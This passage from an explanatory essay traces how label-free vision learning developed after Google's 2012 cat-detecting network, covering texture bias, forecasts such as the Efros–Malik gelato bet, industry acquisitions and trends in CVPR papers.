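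The 90.2% may also give too favourable an impression, since two patches from the same object are usually close together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's answer changes with distance. The probability of "same object" for two patches that really do share one followed

P(d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c,

where d is the distance between them in patches. On one set of pictures, λ was about 5.5 for DINOv3, so the part of the signal that depends on distance fell to 37% of its initial strength after 5.5 patches. The constant c was about 0.43, the level at which the probability stopped falling. On another set, the probe correctly joined 97.5% of pairs on the smallest objects but only 61.6% on the largest.

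Singal notes that some decline is expected because neighbouring patches have similar features anyway. The probe's mistakes are more informative. It wrongly joined patches from different objects about 12 to 13 points more often when the objects belonged to the same category, while a simple comparison of the patches' features showed a gap of only 5 to 6 points. The signal that remains over long distances therefore seems to reflect an object's category more than its identity. Singal worked alone and tested only a few layers, but the result agrees with the evidence from the red cars. For these networks, the evidence for categories is stronger than the evidence for separate objects.

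### Cats with elephant skin

A network could distinguish all these categories using cues that people would consider irrelevant. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. When people chose one of the two categories, they went by shape about 96% of the time. ResNet-50, trained with ImageNet labels, did so 22% of the time. Because the texture was changed while the shape stayed the same, this is evidence that the network mostly used texture to classify the pictures.

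Geirhos and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of various artworks, which made texture an unreliable clue. This network went by shape 81% of the time, so the preference for texture came more from the training pictures than from the architecture. Supervised training doesn't always produce a strong texture bias either. In 2023 Google researchers reported that a vision transformer with 22 billion weights, trained with labels on a far larger collection, went by shape 87% of the time.

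Katherine Hermann, Ting Chen and Simon Kornblith replied in 2020 that the texture bias depends heavily on how designers alter the pictures during training. Tight random crops increased it, because they often cut away the object's outline. Colour distortion, blur and noise reduced the bias. They also found that a linear classifier could extract more information about shape from a network's hidden features than the network's own answers reflected.

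Training without labels did not remove the bias towards texture. Hermann and colleagues found that the choice of label-free objective had only a small effect, and a 2020 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues found that label-free convolutional networks favoured texture much like supervised ones. This fits what label-free training rewards, since two crops of the same cat often share its fur but not its outline, which makes texture a convenient way to match them. SimCLR's colour distortion and blur make texture a less reliable cue, but supervised training can use them too.

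Labels can introduce shortcuts of their own when researchers add a classifier. In one collection of skin lesion photographs, coloured calibration patches often appear beside benign lesions. Xiang and colleagues trained a linear probe on this collection, with features that measure how well each picture matches a list of verbal descriptions. The patches caused the probe to misjudge 74.9% of malignant lesions in their test. When they removed the training pictures in which their system had detected patches and retrained the probe, the figure fell to 59.9%. The features could represent both the lesion and the patch, and the labelled examples had led the probe to rely on the patch.

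Szegedy and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize cars from the final features of Google's 2012 network, without fine-tuning the network. They then searched for the smallest pixel changes that would alter the classifier's output. Changes that a person could hardly see made it miss cars it had recognized. The same method worked on AlexNet, which was trained with labels, so the weakness did not come from the absence of labels. The classifier could recognize cars from features learned on YouTube frames, but its output also depended on pixel patterns that people don't notice.

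## What did people predict from these results, and were they right?

Jeff Dean said in June 2012 that Google's network had "basically invented the concept of a cat" (Markoff, 2012, *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000*, New York Times). Other people quoted in the article guessed where such networks would lead, and more guesses appeared on blogs and forums. Hardly any included a date or a probability, so before scoring them we have to decide what would have proved them wrong.

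Newspaper readers also started with an exaggerated account of the result. Markoff wrote that the network had roughly doubled the accuracy of earlier efforts at recognizing 20,000 kinds of object. Le and colleagues claimed a 70% improvement, and only about a third of that came from learning without labels.

### Had computation become the limit?

Mark Cummins was building computer vision systems at Google, which had bought his start-up in 2010, according to the *About* page of the blog Educating Silicon. In a post there, *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, he wrote that the paper had convinced him that raw computation was now the main limit on machine learning. It had not been the main limit for the previous twenty years, when support vector machines dominated the field and nobody would have had a good way to use computers a million times faster. Networks that kept improving as they grew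 would change that. Cummins now thought researchers had "a meaningful chance" of building systems that learn as well as animals do. In the long term, he expected this work to matter more than Google's self-driving cars.

He qualified the claim, writing that a data centre sent back from 2050 would not solve machine learning at once, because a lot of work on algorithms remained. For example, networks with nearly record scores on handwritten digits failed completely if someone swapped black and white.

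In the short run, computation was not the main limit. A few months later, AlexNet easily beat Google's network on ImageNet, using two graphics processors where Google had used a thousand machines. The difference came from labels, shared weights, rectified units and dropout. Cummins had heard Hinton describe dropout the day before he wrote his post, and called it a big advance.

Cummins's forecast did better over the following decade, and he was right about the direction of progress. Researchers found uses for far more computation than Google had spent in 2012, and both labelled and label-free systems improved with it. But he was too confident about the method. Much of the progress in label-free learning came from new objectives, and growing a network without changing anything else often improved it only slightly, as with DINOv2. He set no deadline for networks to learn as well as an animal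 does, and they still need much more data than a young animal gets.

Andrew Ng, who had helped lead the experiment, was less sure of that method. He told Markoff it would be "fantastic" if running current algorithms on a larger scale were enough, but his gut feeling was that "we still don't quite have the right algorithm yet". Within a year, his own group found evidence for this when the units in a larger network turned out to be less selective than those in a smaller one. Features learned without labels caught up with those learned with labels only after researchers replaced plain reconstruction with other objectives.

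Ng still thought scale was important. His slides on machine learning (Ng, 2013) showed that accuracy on small photographs depended heavily on the number of features. He concluded that the choice of algorithm mattered, but that algorithms able to handle many features had a big advantage. Contrastive learning and its successors fit that description well. Of the views expressed in June 2012, his has held up best, though almost any technology at an early stage could safely be described as "not quite the right algorithm".

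### A visual cortex by 2020?

David Bader, who directed high-performance computing at Georgia Tech's College of Computing, told Markoff that modelling the full human visual cortex might be within reach before the end of the decade.

Le and colleagues had estimated that the visual cortex was a million times larger than their network, in both neurons and connections. Their network had about a billion weights, so a model on the scale of the cortex would need about 10¹⁵. Reaching that number between 2012 and 2020 would take 20 doublings, or one about every five months.

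The best-known large network of 2020 was GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI with 175 billion weights. It was 175 times the size of Google's 2012 network, or about seven and a half doublings, but still about 5,700 times smaller than Bader had predicted. Image networks grew much less. Even DINOv3, in 2025, had only about seven times as many weights as Google's network. If Bader meant networks trained to do something useful, he was wrong by a factor of thousands.

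He may have meant only that supercomputers would be able to simulate that many connections, whether or not anyone could train them. His "may be" also makes the forecast hard to refute outright. More importantly, size was a poor guide to ability. Ng told Markoff that comparing a network's weights to synapses was "a loose and frankly awful analogy". In 2015, networks with a tiny fraction of the cortex's connections beat the error rate that a trained person had achieved on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Anyone who expected good image recognition only once networks matched the visual cortex in size would have predicted it too late.

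### "Brute force" and "singularity is near"

Piero Scaruffi, who published a newsletter on mind and consciousness, was unimpressed for a different reason. In *Artificial Intelligence and Brute Force*, he called the result "brute force with little or no sophistication". He saw no major conceptual breakthrough, only ideas from the 1950s and 1960s running on thousands of computers. He would have preferred a simulation of the roundworm's 302 neurons. He also wondered whether slow computers had helped earlier researchers by forcing them to be creative.

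Scaruffi was right that the ideas were old, though he dated them too early. The objective was close to Olshausen and Field's sparse coding of 1996, and backpropagation had been popular since 1986. But he treated the lack of new ideas as a reason not to expect much, and AlexNet soon showed that old ideas could work much better on fast processors. His complaint fits label-free learning better, since progress there did require new ideas.

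Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *I See Cats*, called the result "one of the clearest advances in AI in a long time". He said it remained to be seen how well the method would scale, and asked readers to imagine a million cores working on the same task. The 2013 experiments with larger networks suggested that this particular method did not scale well.

The widest range of opinion appeared in a Hacker News thread that drew more than 180 comments. A user had posted Le and colleagues' paper there on 22 June 2012 with "singularity is near" in the title, referring to a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. The first replies asked for the phrase to be removed. One commenter thought the network was half a dozen zeroes short, a factor of about a million, which matches the gap Le and colleagues had estimated between their network and the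 visual cortex.

The user who had posted the paper defended the title. He wrote that if the technique kept working at larger scales, it could lead to accurate speech recognition and to human-level computer vision, which would make manual labour redundant. Computers did learn to recognize speech accurately. In 2016, Microsoft researchers reported matching professional transcribers on a standard set of telephone conversations, but they had trained their networks on recordings with transcripts, which served as labels. Computer vision also improved enormously, but it has not made manual labour redundant, partly because tasks such as washing dishes involve much more than recognizing objects.

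A sceptic in the thread argued that intelligence doesn't follow from processing power. He wrote that computers had become ten orders of magnitude faster since the 1970s, but speech recognition was not much better. His general point may be sound, but speech recognition was a bad example because it was already improving quickly. Markoff's article quotes Yann LeCun calling deep learning the hottest thing in speech recognition.

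Another commenter suggested that the algorithms might already be adequate and the hardware too weak, the reverse of Ng's view, but the following year's experiments favoured Ng. The most accurate guess in the thread, and the narrowest, was a commenter's calculation that Google's 16,000 cores amounted to only five to ten modern graphics processors. Others objected that a graphics "core" does far less than an ordinary one. A year later, Coates and colleagues trained a network with a billion weights on twelve graphics processors in three servers.

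### A bet for one gelato

Unlike these statements, the bet between Alexei Efros and Jitendra Malik had a measure, a deadline and a stake. In *The Revolution Will Not Be Supervised!*, a talk he gave almost ten years later, Efros said that R-CNN's success had surprised him. ImageNet and PASCAL VOC had such different categories that he hadn't expected labels from one to help with the other. He wondered whether the benefit came from the labels or just from more pictures.

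Efros and Malik agreed on the terms of their bet on 23 September 2014. Efros would win if, by 23 September 2015, a method matched or beat R-CNN at PASCAL VOC detection without using any extra human annotations for pretraining. Malik would then buy him a gelato with one scoop of chocolate and one of vanilla. The restriction applied only to pretraining, so a method could still be fine-tuned using the boxes that people had drawn on PASCAL's own training pictures.

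The terms did not specify which year's PASCAL pictures or which version of R-CNN to use, so the target was somewhere around 54%. An early version of the R-CNN paper, *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013), gives 54% on the 2010 pictures, a large jump from the 33% scored by a highly tuned detector that used hand-designed features. Label-free pretraining was well behind and had one year left to match the R-CNN result.

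Two attempts came fairly close. Doersch and colleagues put their patch-prediction network into R-CNN. In the lecture *"Unsupervised" Self Supervised Deep Learning*, James Hays gives its scores on the 2007 pictures and later scores for improved versions.

| Average precision, PASCAL VOC 2007 | No pretraining | Patch prediction, no labels | ImageNet labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 40.7% | 46.3% | 54.2% |
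| With rescaled starting weights | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.8% |
| Larger network, rescaled | 42.4% | 61.7% | 68.6% |

With the original network, patch prediction scored 5.6 points higher than no pretraining, about two fifths of the 13.5-point gain from ImageNet labels.

Wang and Gupta, in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations using Videos*, came closer. They downloaded 100,000 YouTube videos, and a program found patches that were moving and tracked each one for 30 frames. The first and last patches of a track usually show the same object, perhaps from a new angle. The network had to give these two patches more similar codes than the first patch and a patch from another video. Its objective was

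max(0, D₊ − D₋ + 0.5),

where D₊ is the distance between the codes of the two tracked patches and D₋ is the distance to the unrelated one. If the distances are 0.3 and 0.6, the loss is 0.2, and it reaches zero once the unrelated patch is at least 0.5 further away than the tracked one.

A combination of several such networks reached 52% on the 2012 pictures, which Wang and Gupta called "tantalizingly close" to the 54.4% reached by the same kind of combination when the networks started from ImageNet labels. The next best system that used only PASCAL's annotations reached 44%. Other researchers had found the videos by searching YouTube for thousands of keywords, so the sample was not random, but Wang and Gupta did not use the keywords in training.

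Efros came close but lost. The larger network in the table reached 61.7% without ImageNet labels, well above the original R-CNN's 54.2%, but it relied on a way of rescaling starting weights that Philipp Krähenbühl, Doersch and colleagues published in November 2015, two months after the deadline. So label-free pretraining did beat R-CNN, as the terms required, but too late to win the bet. Winning this way would have meant little, because the same network reached 68.6% with ImageNet labels. The result mainly shows that larger networks are better detectors.

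A fairer test compares the same network pretrained on the same pictures with and without labels. In November 2019, MoCo's label-free pretraining narrowly beat pretraining with ImageNet labels on PASCAL VOC. This took five years instead of the one Efros had allowed in his bet. Once researchers had a good label-free objective, the pictures alone were about as useful for detection as the pictures and labels together.

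By then pretraining of any kind mattered less. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018) reports that detectors that started from random weights matched pretrained ones on COCO if they trained for longer, even with a tenth of the training data. Pretraining on ImageNet sped up learning but didn't necessarily improve final accuracy. This doesn't settle the bet, because COCO has many more labelled pictures than PASCAL VOC. But the advantage of pretraining with ImageNet labels was already shrinking when label-free pretraining caught up with it.

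Hays concludes that the bet was "just a bit premature". That is fair to Efros's view of labels, but generous about his timing.

### How much was the 2012 result worth as evidence?

Cummins wrote that his confidence had gone up "several notches". He gave no figures, but invented ones can show how large an update the result could justify. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance, or odds of 3 to 7, that the label-free methods of 2012 would keep improving substantially as networks and data sets grew. Under Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its chance if the hypothesis is false.

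At first she reads only the abstract. It describes a face detector learned without labels and a 70% improvement on ImageNet that started from the same kind of features. She thinks a result like this had a 60% chance of appearing if the hypothesis is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 6, so the odds become 18 to 7, a probability of 72%.

Then she reads the control experiments, in which unsupervised pretraining accounted for only about a third of the improvement. A large labelled network could therefore have produced most of it even if label-free methods scaled badly, and small gains from pretraining were already familiar in 2012. She raises her estimate of how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false from 10% to 30%. The new estimate replaces the first because both concern the same experiment, and it cuts the likelihood ratio to 2.

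| What the forecaster knows | Chance if true | Chance if false | Likelihood ratio | Her probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | | 30% |
| The abstract | 60% | 10% | 6 | 72% |
| The abstract and the controls | 60% | 30% | 2 | 46% |
| Also the larger network of 2013 | 20% | 60% | 1/3 | 22% |

The last row adds a result from 2013, when a network with six times as many weights produced units that were less selective. She thinks this result was three times as likely if the hypothesis is false as if it is true, and her probability ends up lower than it was at the start.

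On 10,000 categories, the large network beat the previous best result only with unsupervised pretraining, which supports the hypothesis. A forecaster who gave this more weight could reasonably use a ratio of 3 for the original paper and reach 56%. But anyone who accepts the controls has to update much less than the abstract suggests.

Cummins made the broader claim that machine learning in general was short of computation, and the controls matter less for that claim. The labelled network's large gain supports it too. The two hypotheses were easy to confuse in 2012 because one network seemed to confirm both. Within months, labelled networks took the lead, which supported the broader hypothesis but not the narrower one.

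Another reason to revise forecasts only slightly comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. In a 2017 essay he argued that the first impressive things computers do are usually the ones whose difficulty people had overestimated. For example, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers who had thought a program would need something like general intelligence to become world chess champion learned mostly that it didn't.

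Faces may be a similar case. They appear often in videos and always have the same arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth, so they suit a method that saves effort on common patterns. The weaker scores for cats and bodies also suggest this. The surprising face unit is therefore partly evidence that faces are easier than expected, and only partly evidence that the method is more capable than expected.

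How much the result should change someone's forecast also depends on what they already expected. According to Google's announcement, its team had suspected before the experiment that much larger networks would be significantly more accurate, so the result should have changed their forecasts less than an outsider's. Cummins was somewhere in between. In an earlier post on Educating Silicon, he had described results from deep networks as "very exciting", at a time when most of the field had abandoned such networks.

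### Did forecasts move?

Cummins left the clearest written record of someone raising their expectations because of this experiment, though he gave no number. Such records are rare. Most people who commented in June 2012 had published no earlier forecast, so nobody can tell whether the result changed their minds or they already held the views they expressed.

Some expectations for unsupervised learning later fell. In December 2014, a commenter in the Hacker News thread *Large Scale Deep Learning* (coderush, 2014) advised newcomers to focus on supervised learning, saying that the best research of the previous two years had made less use of unsupervised techniques "than initially expected".

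Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is an exception because he published a forecast before the result and returned to it afterwards. On 31 December 2011, he wrote that he was once again leaving his prediction for roughly human-level AI unchanged. His prediction was a log-normal distribution that peaked at 2025, with a mean of 2028 and a long tail of later dates. In an October 2023 interview, he still gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028.

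To compare the two forecasts, the 2011 curve has to be turned into a probability. Counting from the end of 2011, its peak is 14 years away and its mean 17. The median of a log-normal distribution is the cube root of the peak times the square of the mean:

(14 × 17²)^(1/3) ≈ 15.9 years,

which is late in 2027. The same curve gives about a 20% chance that human-level AI would arrive before the 2023 interview. Since it had not arrived, the remaining probability has to be spread over later dates, and the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 comes to about 46%. Legg's 50% is thus very close to what he would have said if he had fallen asleep in 2011 and learned on waking only that human-level AI did not exist yet. Twelve years of results, including Google's face unit, left almost no trace in the number. He may have expected roughly the progress that occurred, in which case he had no reason to update.

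Legg also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a system that would learn basic vision, sound, movement and language and use them to solve simple problems. By the end of 2019, separate systems could do each of these in a rudimentary way, but no well-known system combined them. DeepMind's Gato came closer in 2022, with a single network that captioned pictures, chatted, played video games and controlled a robot arm. If Gato is generously counted as a proto-AGI, Legg's predicted date was two or three years too early.

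Surveys cover more people but follow each one less closely. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom questioned four groups, including highly cited AI researchers, in 2012 and 2013. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has run larger surveys of people who had published at leading machine learning conferences.

| Survey | What machines would have to do | Year by which respondents gave it a 50% chance |
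|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | The same | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The same | 2047 |

The second row's forecast is 21 years more pessimistic than the first's, which is better explained by the survey questions and respondents than by experts losing confidence as deep learning took off. The second question set a much higher bar and went to different people. In 2016, AI Impacts asked some of its respondents when machines could carry out every occupation, instead of every task. They gave a 50% chance of this in about 120 years, compared with about 45 years for every task. Those respondents had first given dates for several particular occupations, which may have led them to place "all occupations" later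 still. Differences this large would hide any plausible reaction to a single experiment.

The surveys were also badly timed for isolating the effect of Google's result. That would have required asking the same people the same question shortly before and shortly after June 2012. Müller and Bostrom collected their answers after the result had made the news, and they started at around the time AlexNet won its contest. AI Impacts began its survey four years later, a few months after DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players. There is also no good earlier survey to compare them with. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, knew of only one expert survey on human-level AI before 2005. In that survey, from 1972, 27% of 67 computer scientists expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years and 42% thought it would take more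 than 50.

The date experts forecast in AI Impacts' survey moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after barely changing in the previous six years. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys. These releases are the obvious possible causes, but the survey can't separate their effect from that of everything else that happened that year. Nobody was measuring whether the 2012 result caused a similar shift.

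Individual published forecasts don't fill the gap. Muehlhauser examined a collection of 65 and found that about 70% came from three sources. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close-knit group of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Kruel's interviews took place around the time of these results, but he asked each person only once, so the answers don't show whether anyone's opinion changed. Muehlhauser warned against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in such a collection. Statistical studies of old forecasts can also suffer from data errors. MIRI's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced a paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala on how people predict AI, and now carries a notice that the paper's findings rest on such an error.

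A few people in the collection returned to the subject. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an explosion in machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years, sixteen years later than his earlier guess. The collection has only three individual forecasts from between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated computing power to the point where it would match the brain's, which is also how Bader arrived at his date for the visual cortex.

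In the same 2017 essay, Yudkowsky made the stronger claim that no single result short of human-level AI would produce general agreement that such AI was close. A fire alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He compared AI results to smoke under a door, because people can always argue about what a result means. AlphaGo's victory did change his own view, making him think that the human brain's general learning ability was easier to imitate with large amounts of computation than he had supposed. But he did not expect others to draw the same conclusion.

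The reception of Google's experiment fits Yudkowsky's description. Cummins was convinced by the paper that a path to animal-level perception was open, Ng doubted the algorithm, and Scaruffi considered the work brute force. They agreed on what the network had done but not on what it was evidence for. One result that failed to produce agreement doesn't show that every future result will fail too, and the 2023 survey suggests that much of the field can change its mind within a year. However, Yudkowsky's claim is about agreement, and the average view can shift without it.

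He also offered a way to get forecasts that someone can score. At a conference, he asked a panel of prominent researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said putting away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any, and the other said scoring 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. Nobody seems to have asked Cummins, Ng or Scaruffi such a question in June 2012. Their answers would have been more useful than anything they did say about how far the new networks would go.

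## How did the results change research priorities and investment?

Companies that hired researchers and bought laboratories were risking money, so their decisions may be better evidence of what they believed than public comments on Google's June 2012 experiment, since most commentators lost nothing if they were wrong. Google's team had started in 2011, before the experiment was famous, inside X, the company's secretive laboratory for long-shot projects. By the time newspapers covered the experiment, Markoff reported, Google had moved the work to the division that ran its search business. The researchers hoped to use it for image search, speech recognition and translation.

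Four larger decisions followed in the next two years.

| Decision | Date | Money | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google buys DNNresearch, the company of Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever | March 2013 | $44 million | Reported later; Google announced no price |
| Facebook opens an AI laboratory under Yann LeCun | December 2013 | None published | |
| Google buys DeepMind | January 2014 | $400 million to $650 million | Press reports; Google confirmed only the purchase |
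| Baidu hires Andrew Ng as chief scientist | May 2014 | $300 million over five years | Press reports of Baidu's plan for its new research centre |

DNNresearch had no products. According to Understanding AI, Hinton and his two students set it up after AlexNet's win so that a large company could hire them by buying it. Cade Metz writes in *Genius Makers* that Baidu offered $12 million, and Hinton responded by holding an auction in December 2012, in which Google, Microsoft and DeepMind also bid. He stopped it at $44 million because he wanted to work at Google. Jeff Dean's team there, the group behind the cat experiment, helped Google win. Hinton had spent the previous summer with the team, and when the sale became public he wrote that he was betting on it to make the next breakthroughs.

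Facebook wanted software that could identify what was in users' posts and pictures and choose which to show. LeCun described a broader, long-term aim of making major advances in AI. He had spent much of his career on convolutional networks trained with labels, and he was in the audience when Krizhevsky presented AlexNet in Florence. According to Understanding AI, which cites Metz, LeCun stood up afterwards and said "This is proof," calling AlexNet a turning point for computer vision.

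DeepMind's best-known result when Google bought it was a network that learned to play seven Atari games from the pixels on the screen. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis has said that the sale let him spend his time on research instead of raising money. Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, explained Google's interest at the TED conference in March 2014. He said that Google had run machine learning on YouTube and it had discovered cats, which persuaded the company that there was something important in the method. He then praised DeepMind for learning in the same unsupervised way, though he was using "unsupervised" loosely, because the Atari network learned from the game's score.

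Baidu had opened an institute for deep learning in January 2013, more than a year before it hired Ng. He said the company's data and its willingness to build large computers out of graphics processors attracted him. He also liked to describe a circle in which a better product brings more users, who supply more data, which improves the product.

### Cats, ImageNet or speech?

Page's remark is the most direct evidence that the unsupervised result led to a large investment. He had the authority to approve the purchase of DeepMind, and he brought up the connection himself. But he was explaining the decision after making it, and a story about cats would have appealed to his audience. DeepMind also had a striking result of its own, which had already attracted Facebook's interest.

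Google's first move also came before AlexNet won its contest that autumn, which makes the unsupervised result the more likely cause. But the team used the same software to train speech networks, which Google had another reason to value.

Speech recognition changed before either of the two vision results appeared. According to Understanding AI, Hinton's group trained a speech network on Nvidia's graphics processors in 2009, and the quality of the results surprised him. He told about a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia's cards, then asked the company for a free one, which it refused. Microsoft scientists presented their own speech work in 2011. That same year, Hinton's student Navdeep Jaitly showed during an internship at Google that a deep network could beat the company's existing recognizer. Google used such a network for voice search in the Android version it released in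 July 2012.

These speech networks learned from transcribed recordings, but many first went through unsupervised pretraining. They are therefore evidence for the methods Hinton had promoted since 2006, but not for the claim that a network can learn categories by itself. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton similarly wrote in a 2015 *Nature* review that unsupervised learning "had a catalytic effect in reviving interest in deep learning" but that purely supervised successes had since overshadowed it.

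The way companies used their new researchers mostly supports the case for labels. In June 2013 Chuck Rosenberg, of Google's image search team, described a new feature that let people search their own photographs for things like "flower" without having tagged them. His team used software that Dean and Ng's group had built in the cat project, but it trained networks similar to AlexNet on labelled pictures. In tests, these networks had twice the average precision of the other methods the team had tried, and Google launched the feature in a little over six months. At Baidu, Ng's group became known for Deep Speech, a speech recognizer that it presented in December 2014 after training it on thousands of hours of transcribed recordings.

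Sales of graphics processors support the same conclusion. Nvidia released CUDA, its system for running general programs on these chips, in 2006. Downloads peaked in 2009 and fell for the next three years, and in 2012 the company was worth less than $10 billion. Understanding AI credits AlexNet with making Nvidia's chips the industry standard for training neural networks. Google's experiment could not have done this, since it ran on ordinary processors. Nvidia was worth more than $3 trillion by late 2024, but most of the increase came after 2022, when companies were buying chips for language models, so it is a poor measure of what people concluded from AlexNet.

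Some of the decisions that made the boom possible predate both vision results. Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google started its own project in 2011. If Le and colleagues had found no face unit, Google would still have had a team working on large networks, useful results in speech, and a reason to bid for Hinton. AlexNet's influence is harder to dismiss, because without it there would have been no auction in December 2012 and probably no photograph search the following summer.

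### What Ng and Dean concluded

In a 2016 article for the *Harvard Business Review*, Ng told executives that almost all of AI's recent progress came from systems that take an input, such as a photograph, and produce a simple response, such as yes or no. Engineers built these systems with supervised learning, and he advised companies to look for tasks of that kind. He has since said in interviews that he gave unsupervised learning too much weight in the early years of deep learning. He didn't give up on the idea, but he concluded that it had been too early to build on it.

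Dean had less to retract, because his paper on DistBelief had already presented the ImageNet result simply as evidence for larger models. In later talks he has likewise described the YouTube network as an early sign that bigger models trained on more data give better results. That lesson applies equally to labelled and unlabelled data, which may be why Google could change its methods so quickly after AlexNet. The company had invested in software for training large networks, which worked just as well with labels.

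### LeCun's cake

While companies were making money from labels, some researchers argued that labels would eventually run out. LeCun made the best-known version of this argument in a December 2016 lecture at NIPS, the main machine learning conference. He said that if intelligence were a cake, unsupervised learning would be the cake itself, supervised learning the icing, and reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) the cherry.

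LeCun based the comparison on how much information each kind of training provides. A reward provides a few bits, and only for some examples. A label or other human-supplied answer provides 10 to 10,000 bits per example. Predicting missing parts of a video can provide millions. LeCun argued that a machine needs a great deal of information to set its many weights, and that only the last kind of training provides enough.

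ImageNet's labels contain far fewer bits than its pictures. Choosing one category out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The labels on AlexNet's 1.2 million training pictures therefore contained at most about 12 million bits, or one bit for every five of the network's weights. A single colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, with 8 bits for each of the three colour values, takes up 1.2 million bits before compression, so ten such pictures contain as many bits as all the labels.

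This argument is weak because it counts all bits equally. Most of the bits in a photograph describe details like the grain of the carpet, and such details had made plain reconstruction a poor objective. The methods that later succeeded didn't need millions of bits per question either. SimCLR's network has to pick the altered copy of a photograph out of 8,191 candidates, and the answer contains only 13 bits, barely more than an ImageNet label. The advantage is that a program can generate new questions of this kind without human labour. LeCun was right that learning would have to rely mainly on unlabelled data, but the number of bits in the pixels was not a good reason to think so.

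Research had already begun to shift toward self-supervised learning before his lecture. Efros dates the change to a conference in Santiago in December 2015, where researchers presented the first four papers on self-supervised vision, including patch prediction and the tracking of moving objects. LeCun liked Efros's talk and recommended it on Facebook. LeCun's laboratory at Facebook, now Meta, then did more than any other company's to develop these methods, producing DeepCluster, MoCo, SwAV, SEER, DINO and the masked autoencoder between 2018 and 2021. In 2021, LeCun and his colleague Ishan Misra called self-supervised learning the "dark matter of intelligence".

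Language models changed the research agenda again. In 2023, Efros said his field suffered from "GPT-envy". OpenAI's GPT-3 could perform a new task after reading a few examples of it, whereas a vision network usually needed fine-tuning. Masked autoencoders did not seem to improve enough with size, he said, so his group trained a vision model the way language models are trained, but without using any language. They converted 1.68 billion images into 420 billion tokens, about 250 per image, and trained a network to predict the next token. The training images included video frames and pairs such as a photograph and an outline of its objects. Given several such pairs and then a new photograph, the trained network produces the outlines. Jitendra Malik, who had won the bet against Efros, was a co-author.

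The project also shows how priorities had shifted. Efros still wanted to learn from the visual world instead of text, but he no longer tried to keep human annotations out of the training data. His team mixed annotated and unannotated pictures because both could be written as sequences of tokens.

### Fewer papers called "unsupervised"

Lao measured the change in research by counting terms in paper titles at the main computer vision conferences. At CVPR, the largest of them, the share of papers with "unsupervised" in the title reached nearly 4% in 2021 and fell to about 1% by 2025. Titles with "self-supervised" also peaked around 2021, so researchers had not just swapped one term for the other. Lao excluded papers on unsupervised domain adaptation, the separate problem of adjusting a trained network to a new kind of picture.

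The wording of titles can follow fashion, so Lao also used a language model to review the full text of 17,435 CVPR papers. The share counted as unsupervised or self-supervised rose from 10.1% in 2015 to 22.2% in 2021, stayed high until 2023, then fell to 15.5% in 2024 and 12.9% in 2025.

A falling share does not necessarily mean less research, because CVPR itself grew, from about 1,660 accepted papers in 2021 to 2,870 in 2025. On Lao's full-text figures, that works out to about 370 unsupervised or self-supervised papers in each of those years. There were about 420 in 2024, so the area has shrunk recently, but only to its size in 2021, at the height of its popularity. Between 2021 and 2025, the number of papers with "unsupervised" in the title fell from about 65 to about 30.

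Lao offers three explanations for the decline. The first is that a new method that learns from scratch will look weak beside one that starts from DINO's features, even though both count as unsupervised, so researchers may find it more rewarding to build on those features. The second is that unsupervised learning has become a standard tool. A paper that uses DINOv2 to find tumours is likely to mention tumours in the title and DINOv2 in the methods section. The third is that users don't care how a network was trained as long as it works.

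The figures best fit the second explanation, that researchers mainly changed how they described their work, because title counts fell faster than full-text counts. The first explanation also has some support. Lao and several assistants read all 287 CVPR papers from 2020 to 2025 with "unsupervised" in the title, and found that a growing share relied on a network someone else had pretrained. Most of these networks came from a few families, such as DINO, CLIP, MoCo and SwAV. But researchers would use such networks whether they felt pressure from comparisons or just found them convenient. Lao has no separate evidence about users, and says the statistics show the trend but don't establish its cause.

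Fewer groups may now be able to find the next training objective. A university researcher can download DINOv3 and apply it to a new problem in an afternoon, but can't repeat its training run on 1.7 billion pictures with a different objective to see which works better. Lao worries that this discourages people from trying ideas that would look promising only at a larger scale. The 2012 experiment raised a similar concern, but Coates and colleagues reproduced it within a year on three servers, and nobody has done the same for DINOv3.

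### Betting on world models

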